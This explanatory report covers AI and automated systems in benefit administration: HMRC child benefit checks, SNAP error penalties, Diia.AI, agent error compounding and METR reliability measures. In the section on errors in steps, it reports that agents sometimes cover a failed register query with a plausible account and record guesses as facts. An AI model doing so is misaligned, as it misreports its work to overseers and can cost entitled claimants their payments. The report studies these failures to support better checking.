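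Payroll records cannot clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, because the records do not cover them. According to The Detail, these people make up most of the cases. Advice groups also warned HMRC that a month was a short time to reply because its letters can take weeks to arrive, and suggested asking people directly whether they had travelled at all.

HMRC at first opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, then raised the limit to 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked every case, and staff called and texted people to find out whether they understood the letters. Under the first limit, a fault in the procedure could affect at most 50 more people a week, none of whom would lose money straight away, whereas in October 2025 it could have affected over 5,000 more in a single week.

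### Developments since the audit

The audit came out on 24 June 2026. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, also opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and took written evidence until 3 July. The Treasury Committee had called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025.

In the letter of 2 September, Marks accepts all the auditors' recommendations and reports that the scheme has moved from its trial phase to normal operation. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. At the limit of 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have raised that limit considerably. It had closed only about 650 cases, and almost half of the claimants in those cases were ineligible. HMRC was again expanding the scheme before it had most of the results, though this time it kept paying claimants while they gathered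 evidence. The ineligible share could still rise, because cases with ineligible claimants took longer to close in the first rollout.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years it forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, it proposes to look for absences over a longer period, as the first rollout did by accident. It plans to exclude absences that ended before the person claimed Child Benefit, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk.

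The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is also considering using the travel data to check its own claimants. After HMRC clears a family, the Home Office's records still lack the return journey, so DWP could flag the same family again unless HMRC shares the outcome of its enquiry.

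## Where AI agents now work on benefit cases

In HMRC's travel-data scheme, software produced a list, and staff had to suspend payments to everyone on it. The harm an AI system can do to a claimant likewise depends on what an agency lets it do and what staff must do with its output. By December 2026 governments were using AI to answer questions about benefits, read payslips, look for errors in food-assistance cases and issue certificates from official registers. No known public system lets an AI agent stop a benefit payment on its own.

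### What each system may do

The table sorts current systems by the most powerful action they may take.

| Permitted action | Examples in late 2026 | How an error can harm an entitled person |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | GOV.UK Chat in Britain, Medicaid chatbots in some US states | She reads that she does not qualify and never applies |
| Read documents | Michigan's software for reading payslips | A wrong figure enters her file |
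| Flag cases for staff | Food-assistance tools in Michigan, Nevada and New York City | Staff delay or refuse her claim |
| Query registers and complete a service | Ukraine's Diia.AI | She gets a certificate with wrong data, and another office relies on it |
| Decide and pay, or stop paying | No known AI agent | She loses the money |

Conventional software already has the power in the last row. Michigan's MiDAS issued fraud findings in 2013 by following fixed rules. Haryana is the closest modern example, because it stops pensions based on income figures from what it calls artificial intelligence. But there is no sign that this software is an agent that chooses its own steps.

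*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some countries let AI tools handle routine government cases autonomously, but that more comprehensive use of agents has no precedent. A system can move down the table without any change to its code. For example, if an agency tells staff to suspend every claim that a tool flags, the tool is in effect stopping payments, even though it only flags claims.

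Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort systems into five types by how they work: hand-coded rules, models that experts can inspect, models that experts cannot inspect, general-purpose models and agents. In a sample of highly cited research on government AI, they found that 31% of papers used one type of system to motivate a study of another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. The same caution applies to the cases in Michigan and Australia, which show what happens when an agency treats a failure to respond as guilt or averages wages, whatever the technology, but not how often a language model misreads a payslip.

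### The penalty for errors in food assistance

American states have a strong financial reason to use AI on food-assistance (SNAP) cases. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that under the 2025 budget law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of that cost. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Blake cites a Brookings count that 35 states would have had to contribute at that year's error rates.

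Because the penalty rises in steps, a small reduction in errors can save a state a lot of money. Suppose a state distributes $1 billion a year in food assistance and has an error rate of 6.1%. If it has to pay 5% of the cost at that rate, it owes $50 million. If it prevents $2 million of errors, its rate falls to 5.9% and it owes nothing. Software companies use the penalty in their marketing. John Maynard, a solutions architect at SAS, which sells a tool for finding SNAP errors, said that what states had once considered a "nice-to-have" had rapidly become a "must-have".

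The error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a state cannot lower it by paying everybody too little. The rate does not measure fraud, and most of the errors are unintentional. It also leaves out wrongful refusals, according to a Brookings analysis cited in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A financial commentator told Blake that the government measures those separately. A state can therefore lower its rate by turning away eligible people whose benefits are hard to calculate.

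Suppose an office pays 1,000 entitled households $300 a month each. In 200 of them, earnings vary so much that the payment is wrong by $100. The office then asks those 200 for more documents, and 50 give up.

| | Before | After 50 households give up |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 1,000 | 950 |
| Total paid | $300,000 | $285,000 |
| Errors | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Official error rate | 6.7% | 5.3% |
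| Rate if lost benefits counted as underpayments | 6.7% | 10% |

The office has avoided the penalty without making any payment more accurate. If the official rate counted the $15,000 that the 50 households lost, it would rise to 10%. To measure such losses, auditors would have to check a sample of refused and abandoned applications as well as payments.

Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, defends the penalty and argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households that improper payments affect most. Underpaid families do have less to spend on food, and the penalty gives states a reason to find them. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group, asks Congress to give states more time. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost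 Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* calls for eventual repeal and warns that some states may leave the programme. The group accepts that accuracy matters, but says a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to reach people who need it. Counting wrongful refusals in the payment error rate would answer part of that objection and keep the incentive Rachidi wants.

ProPublica reports that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's recipients, lost SNAP after July 2025 while an underfunded agency was applying the new law. Florida had the next largest fall, at less than 16%. Some of these people may no longer qualify under the new rules, so the totals do not measure wrongful exclusion. But the large difference between states suggests that administration contributed substantially to the losses.

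### How states use AI to find SNAP errors

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, but that the tool could eventually scan every case before payment. The department also has software that reads documents such as payslips and enters the figures, which staff can verify.

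In three months, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. If the average household received $300 a month, the cases it reviewed were worth about $5.3 million a month. At the national error rate, about $560,000 of that would be wrong. On these assumptions, the tool found roughly a quarter of the errors. A check before approval cannot find errors that arise later, such as when someone changes jobs.

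Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Without that number, nobody outside the department can tell how much work the $150,000 required or how many applicants had to wait. A false flag can delay a new applicant's first payment, whereas the state can keep paying someone who already receives benefits while a worker checks the case.

Other states are buying similar tools:

- Nevada spent about $1 million on the SAS product, which gives each potential error a risk score so that workers can start with the likeliest mistakes. SAS says it helped them find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. The state says the tool has not led to wrongful denials or delays.
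- West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027.
- Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. Seven members of Congress objected that the technology was relatively unproven.

New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case, as Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*. The consulting firm McKinsey helped develop the AI, and the city plans to take over the work.

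Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that staff make the decisions. This differs from MiDAS, which could issue a fraud finding overnight. But Knezek also told the senators that MiCARA could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the error rate the state wants to reduce does not measure fraud. MiDAS went wrong in the same way, by treating a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty. Michele Gilman, whose account of MiDAS appeared earlier, told States Newsroom that reviewers need to understand the limits of such tools to avoid deferring to them too much.

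AI is reaching other American programmes more slowly. Axios reports that some states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that New Hampshire is working to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims with Google's Gemini model. The Medicaid work requirements that begin in 2027 will give states more documents to check and so more reason to automate the checks.

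### How Diia.AI issues a certificate

Ukraine has gone further than Britain or the American states in letting an agent complete a service. Its government portal and app, Diia, has an assistant called Diia.AI that runs on Gemini. The assistant first issued income certificates on the portal. In May 2026 the government added it to the app, where it issues residence certificates for adults and children and helps people pay traffic fines, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry still described it as an open beta, a public test version.

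Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, outlines the architecture in an article (Fedorov, in *Diia.AI*). UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* adds the login step, and Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates* describes what users see in the app. Together they give this sequence:

1. Identity: the user logs in, which tells Diia whose records it may use.
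2. Request: she types something like "I need an income certificate", and a filter blocks harmful or suspicious messages.
3. Choice of service: the language model works out what she wants. For a residence certificate, the app also asks whom it is for.
4. Register query and rule check: Diia handles the register data inside its own secure system and keeps them from the cloud-based model. It must also establish that she may have the document, for instance that she is the child's parent, but these accounts do not explain how.
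5. Action: Diia produces the certificate. For a fine, the driver reviews the details and presses the payment button himself.
6. Record: an income certificate goes to the user's account, with a notification by email. The receipt for a fine appears in the chat.

Step 4 keeps her income from the language model, so the model cannot copy it incorrectly. It can still choose the wrong service, and Fedorov writes that identical questions may get different answers.

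The design does not protect against errors in the source record. If the register has the wrong income, the certificate will too, and a benefit office may accept it as proof. The user at least sees the document before she passes it on, a chance Dutch employees may not get with their official income figure.

People have mostly used the portal's assistant for advice. By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had tried it and received just over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, so at most about 3% of users obtained one. Far more people have used the agent in the app. The ministry puts the number at 3 million in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). The ministry has said much less about how often the agent makes mistakes.

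The next step would bring the agent closer to benefits. The Ukrainian news site Internetua reported in August 2026 that Diia would use register data, such as a person's status as a student, to suggest programmes and payments she qualifies for. The ministry planned to launch the first such service by the end of the year. This could help people who do not know what they are entitled to. But someone whose record lacks the right status would get no suggestion and might conclude that she does not qualify. She would have no decision to appeal, because no agency would have refused her.

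### Plans in Britain and the United Arab Emirates

Britain's main system is much more restricted. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using 80,000 pages of official guidance. By its public launch in May 2026, over 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions in about seven weeks, most often about tax, transport and benefits. The Government Digital Service, which built it, says in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that the chatbot does not try to give advice and that it filters out personal information. It therefore cannot look up or change a claimant's file.

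GDS has also tested an agent that helps people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and take a next step, such as applying for a job or apprenticeship. *GOV.UK app*, a GDS page on plans for the service, lists "agentic answers" for March 2027. These would let GOV.UK Chat take several steps to find a better answer, and the new architecture would let GDS add other abilities later.

In December 2025 GDS wrote that it was exploring simple transactions through the chat, inspired by Diia.AI (*GOV.UK has entered the chat*, 2025). It was also experimenting with passing users to a department's own AI agent. This handoff would create a new kind of link, in which one agent's interpretation of a question becomes another's input. If the first agent wrongly assumes that a mother is married, the second may apply the rules for couples.

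A project in Liverpool will combine information from several public services to help advisers find young people who need support. Work begins in January 2027, and trained professionals will make the decisions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). This project also flags people, but here a flag leads to an offer of help. Advisers waste time on false flags, and young people who are missed go without support.

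The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target, which is to convert half of government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, August 2026). In October the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told the newspaper Emarat Al Youm that agents would deliver half of federal services. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cabinet has since approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Dubai has a separate programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

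These are plans, and the 50% is hard to interpret because an agent that drafts a strategy paper and one that decides a pension claim could both count towards it, though only the second can leave somebody without money. ANI quotes Huda Al Hashimi, who commented on the project's launch, as saying "Human leads, AI enables". It is unclear from this whether a person would approve each decision or only supervise the system.

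### When claimants use AI too

Claimants have started using AI faster than agencies have let it act on cases. A language model can explain the rules, draft an application or write an appeal. An agent could also collect documents, watch deadlines and check an online account for new letters. MiDAS put its questionnaires in accounts that former claimants had no reason to open, so an agent that checked those accounts could have protected many of these claimants.

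Schmitz and colleagues studied whether this help is overloading government offices, a problem they call "agentic flooding". They looked for surges in demand across 2,288 services in 12 countries. To include a case, they required a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 countries, nine of them in benefits and social protection. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

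In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. The study found no clear examples of agents navigating government websites on their own. That may be partly because officials can recognise a long AI-written letter more easily than a short online form filled in by an agent.

Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants there had become more likely to win. In Brazil, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to apply for a temporary disability benefit.

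The study does not prove that AI caused the surges. Some began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and policy changes or a weaker economy can also increase demand. But the study probably excluded many real cases because it required a public attribution.

Longer submissions can overload an office even if the number of cases stays the same. Suppose an appeals office receives 900 cases a month, each takes two hours, and staff have exactly the 1,800 hours they need. If AI-written letters raise the average to two and a half hours, staff can finish only 720 cases a month. The backlog grows by 180 cases a month and reaches 2,160 after a year, which is three months' work. Everyone waits longer for a correction, including people who wrote their own short letters.

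A surge of appeals can also mean that many decisions are wrong. Most of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong, but few people appealed. If every accused person had used AI to write a protest, the agency would have faced a huge surge, and most of the protests against the fraud findings would have been justified. An agency should check how many of the new appeals succeed before it tries to discourage them.

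Governments responded in just over half of the 84 cases. In 21 they introduced their own AI tools, for example to detect fake medical certificates, and in 14 they made submissions harder. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to work, and agencies can introduce them quickly. But these obstacles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. A government may also face higher costs even when every new claim is valid. Britain's DWP bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so better access would require more money or less generous benefits.

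Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare by identifying the most exposed services, clarifying which responses are legal, and adding digital identity checks to those services. Such checks would let an agency limit the number of submissions per person and fill in details it already has, but they would also add another step that can fail. In Jharkhand, people whose cards had no Aadhaar number lost food because of an identity check, so a benefits office that adds these checks needs another route for people who cannot pass them.

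## How errors spread when AI agents work in steps

The food-assistance tools in Michigan and Nevada do one job each and leave the decision to a worker. An agent with access to several registers could do most of the work on a claim before anyone looked at it, and an early mistake could affect every later step. Multiplying error rates, as with the chain of five 1% checks, gives only a rough idea of how often this would happen, because it treats the checks as independent, whereas each step an agent takes starts from what it wrote earlier.

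### How one mistake reaches the next step

In the cleaner's claim, an agent might search the population register, find a man at her address and assume he is her partner, when he is her lodger. The agent would then request his earnings, add them to hers, apply the income limit for couples and draft a refusal. Every step after the assumption would be correct, so a supervisor who checked the sums would find nothing wrong.

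Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, call this the snowball effect. An early error, they write, can make the final result irrelevant even if every later step looks logical. They work at Google and describe failures in commercial systems, but they don't measure how common each kind is.

An agent can also record a guess as a fact. Suppose the payroll file has no wages for March, so the agent estimates €900 from February's wages and enters it as the cleaner's income. A housing office that uses the same field cannot tell this number from one an employer reported. Robodebt's averages became debts in much the same way. *From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) recommends treating a model's intermediate outputs as evidence open to challenge. In a benefit file, this could mean storing the €900 with a note that it is an unconfirmed estimate based on February.

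The number of such entries depends on how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Suppose 1,000 claims each raise one question that a model cannot answer. A model that guesses half the time would add 500 guesses to the files, while one that guesses 5% of the time would add 50.

An agent with access to the registers can look up many answers, so it has less need to guess. But some facts about claimants, such as whether the man at the cleaner's address is her lodger, are not in any register. The agent has to ask about those or leave the question open.

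A failed query can do similar damage if the agent doesn't report it. Suppose the cleaner is entitled to a supplement because her child has a disability award. The agent queries the disability register, the request times out, and the agent continues anyway. Her file now looks the same as if the register had no record of an award, and she loses the supplement. In conventional software, programmers decide in advance what happens when a query fails, but an agent may handle the same failure differently each time. According to Sinha and colleagues, agents often fill the gap left by a failed call with a plausible account when they should report the error.

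An agency can guard against this by having ordinary software log every unanswered query and hold the claim until someone has dealt with the query. The agency should also repeat its tests whenever it upgrades the model, because the new model may handle failed queries differently.

A second agent can catch the first one's mistakes, but it may catch fewer if both use the same language model. Both may misread a rule in the same way, for example by counting child maintenance as income when the law ignores it, and the second agent would then approve the first one's result. Suppose the first agent makes a mistake in 5% of claims and the second catches 90% of those. Only 0.5% of claims would still contain a mistake. If both agents shared half of those mistakes, and the second caught 90% of the other half, the figure would be 2.75%, more than five times as high.

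Better models may not solve this. *Position* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that large models accept each other's answers more often because their explanations are more persuasive. A fixed program that recalculates the award would not repeat the misreading, but it would still treat the lodger as a partner if the file listed them as one.

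Finally, agents summarise long files, and a summary can leave out the doubt in its source. Suppose a caseworker records a neighbour's unconfirmed report that the cleaner may have moved out in June. The agent writes in its summary that she moved out in June. A second agency receives only the summary and stops her local benefits from that month. The Dutch fraud database had this effect without AI, because staff who found a name there could treat a possible fraud as a fact.

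### Agents compared with fixed software

Fixed software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. If an auditor finds one wrong decision, the agency can look for every other case that meets the same condition and reverse those decisions together, as Australia did with the debts based on averaging. An AI agent may read a payslip correctly one day and misread it the next. The agency then has no faulty rule to search for and may have to reopen cases one at a time.

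Testing is also harder because an agent chooses its own path. Drawing on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that agents behave differently in a chain than when tested alone, and that one biased search result can influence many later actions. These warnings rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they imply that an agency could test each agent separately and still miss failures that occur only when the agents work together.

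An agent can also notice a contradiction that no programmer anticipated. In the Robodebt example, an agent that read Centrelink's file could have seen that the woman's annual wages were consistent with months of no earnings, and either closed the case or asked her when the job began. In Tennessee, an agent could have asked Carlissa Caudill whether she received SSI, a question that was not on TennCare's questionnaire.

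Whether agents ask such questions depends partly on what agencies reward. A question leaves the claim open until the claimant replies. If an agency pays its supplier for each completed case, the supplier has a reason to build an agent that settles doubts without asking the claimant.

### What repeated runs show

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each agent six times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, a model from 2025, performed on tasks near the limit of its ability, which take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been like a coin toss, all six results would have been the same on only 3% of the tasks.

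Results across METR's other models are similar. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis in which all runs in a set had the same outcome in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Agents' results vary between runs, but much less than their average success rates suggest.

This limits what an agency can learn by running an agent twice on each claim. If the two answers differ, a person should look at the claim. But if the agent always misreads a certain kind of claim, both runs will give the same wrong answer. A consistent error is also worse for claimants, because applying again leads to another refusal, as it did for Caudill.

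### What a 27-hour time horizon implies for short cases

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, and agents are usually several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

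A benefits agency needs a success rate much higher than 50%. The simplest way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at a higher rate is to assume a constant failure rate, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The time horizon then works like a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks.

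For a task of t hours, the success rate is 0.5^(t/27). Setting this to 99% gives

0.99 = 0.5^(t/27)

t = 27 × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5 = 27 × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes

If a routine claim took a caseworker 23 minutes, even an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would get 1,000 out of every 100,000 claims wrong. METR similarly notes that solving 1,000 one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task. A model with a long time horizon can complete one difficult piece of work about half the time, but it may still make mistakes when it has to complete thousands of easy ones.

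METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 23-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation from the 50% time horizon. METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, which doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the 23 minutes would become two hours in less than nine months.

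The human times behind these figures are uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in them could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 23 minutes could then be anything from 10 to 54. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. In that range, knowing how long a person needs does little to predict whether an agent will succeed.

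METR's tasks are also mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Adding up a claimant's wages is a task of this kind, but deciding whether two people live together as a couple requires judgement. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding (summarised in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

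### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This would make the 99% figure worse, because if the failure rate starts high and then falls, a larger share of the failures occur early and even short tasks are risky.

The usual way to describe such a change is a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ, to the formula above:

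success rate = 0.5^((t/27)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls during the task when κ is below 1. Zhao cites an analysis that puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The table shows how long a task can be at different success rates, assuming a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Slowly falling rate (κ = 0.9) | Quickly falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
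|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Zhao argues that this kind of curve cannot show that agents become more reliable as they work, because mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes about 75% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, an agent that completed 75% of one-hour tasks would complete only about 5% of ten-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as the work goes on, although it is constant within each task, because almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

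Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. If every task has a constant failure rate, four successes in a row on one task are as likely as one success on a task four times as long. The time horizon for four straight successes should then be shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of four. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the factor was only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, a factor below four means the failure rate rises during a task. Ord later concluded the opposite.

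This inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. The models worked through a series of steps that a computer could check one by one. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the same first steps fell in all four experiments. The longer lists of data in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop.

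An agent given the cleaner's entire file and instructions for the whole claim might therefore misread her first payslip more often than one given only the payslips. Zhao's task was artificial, so an agency would have to check whether this also happens with real files. If it does, tests on short extracts would overstate an agent's accuracy.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how often ten models succeeded on tasks of four lengths, over 23,392 attempts. On average, the models completed 76% of short tasks, 60% of medium ones, 51% of long ones and 52% of very long ones. Some models did worse than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. Compounding that rate predicts 33% on long tasks, which are about four times the length, but the model completed only 22%.

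The paper's conclusion that reliability falls faster than simple compounding predicts is true of some models, but not of the average. The same calculation predicts that the average of 76% would fall to 34% on long tasks, but the actual figure was 51%. Three of the ten models still completed at least 79% of the very long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the failure rate rises as agents work, with a collapse after as few as 16 steps in one experiment. It advises operators to measure reliability on their own tasks rather than rely on benchmarks, which is sensible given how much the results differ between models.

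### Teams of agents and central checking

Agencies could also divide the work on a claim among several agents, with one reading payslips, another searching the population register and a third applying the rules. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, office work and planning in the game Minecraft, for a total of 260 combinations of model, team and task set. Every team had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

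The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while central checking reduced this to 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, not counts of wrong answers. The table compares them with the success rates. The failure ratio, calculated from the success rates, is each team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

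| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification (extra work) | Tasks completed | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system combines their results without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate the answer with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | One agent assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
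| Hybrid | As centralised, but the agents also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Central checking thus cut the extra work by about three quarters compared with independent agents, but cut failed tasks by only 15%, from 63.0% to 53.7%. It did no better than a single agent, which needed about a quarter as many turns. Kim and colleagues report a slightly higher failure ratio for teams, about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that error amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

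Checking did reduce some kinds of mistakes. Arrangements in which agents checked each other's work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The largest improvement was in context omission, where an agent leaves out something it established earlier. The rate of these omissions was 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% with central checking. In a benefits office, a central checker might notice that the summary of the cleaner's file had dropped the words "nobody has confirmed this".

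However, teams can also create errors of their own. An earlier study by Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, including unclear instructions, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. Building on that study, Kim and colleagues measured failures of coordination, such as misread messages or two agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated way of working together, and 1.8% in teams with central checking alone.

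The kind of task mattered more than the average suggests. In financial analysis, central checking raised success from 35% to 63%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately and then combine the results. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each move depends on the last, central checking halved success from 57% to 28%. Benefit claims contain both kinds of work. Separate agents could look up the cleaner's income, address and household at the same time. But which rules apply often depends on earlier answers. For example, the right income limit depends on whether the lodger is a partner. A single agent or ordinary software may handle that part better.

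The models in this study date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, which may weaken the case for teams. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less room to improve and coordination still used part of the budget. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination, so differences between individual teams on those two sets are unreliable.

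None of these experiments used benefit claims. The closest used ordinary office tasks with 16 software tools. Single agents completed 63% of the tasks, and the best teams completed 66%. An agency could test its own agents on closed claims whose correct outcome it knows. It could delete a payslip from one copy of a claim, make a register time out in another and add a lodger to a third, then run each version several times. It could then measure how often the agent refuses an entitled person, how often it asks a question, and how often it reports the missing payslip.

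## Challenging a decision that rests on another agency's data

Tests on closed claims can reduce an agency's errors, but mistakes in another agency's records will still cause some people to lose payments they are entitled to. Many legal protections rest on the assumption that a single office gathers the facts, decides the claim and hears the complaint. When agencies' systems are linked, the office that writes to the claimant may be unable to explain the mistake and have no power to correct it.

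### What a claimant needs

Suppose the tax authority adds a stranger's wages to the cleaner's record. The benefit agency stops her family allowance of €250 a month because her income now looks too high. The housing office pays a rent subsidy of €150 to people who receive the allowance, so it stops that too. To recover everything, she needs:

- notice before the loss, so that she can object while the money is still coming in
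- the data and the rule behind the decision, including where the data came from
- a body able to change the source record, which here is the tax authority and not the agency that wrote to her
- payment while the dispute lasts
- correction of every later decision that relied on the record, including the rent subsidy

Suppose she needs a month to find out what went wrong, and the tax authority takes another month to correct it. The benefit agency then takes two months to restore the allowance, and the housing office takes one more to restore the subsidy. By then she has missed €1,000 in allowance and €750 in subsidy. If both payments had continued, she would have missed none of this money, but she would have to repay the €1,750 if the wages had turned out to be hers.

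Each of these needs has gone unmet. HMRC's claimants received no notice, Carlissa Caudill could not know which data TennCare had overlooked, and Van Eck found that Dutch parents could win back child benefit without also regaining the child budget that depends on it.

### When an earlier output counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Benefit agencies usually need such a law. The law must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision, but Article 22 does not require agencies to notify people before they lose benefits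 or to keep paying them during a dispute.

When one organisation relies on another's data, it can be unclear which of them made the decision. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered this in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it kept the details secret and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

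The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it either, because it lacked the information.

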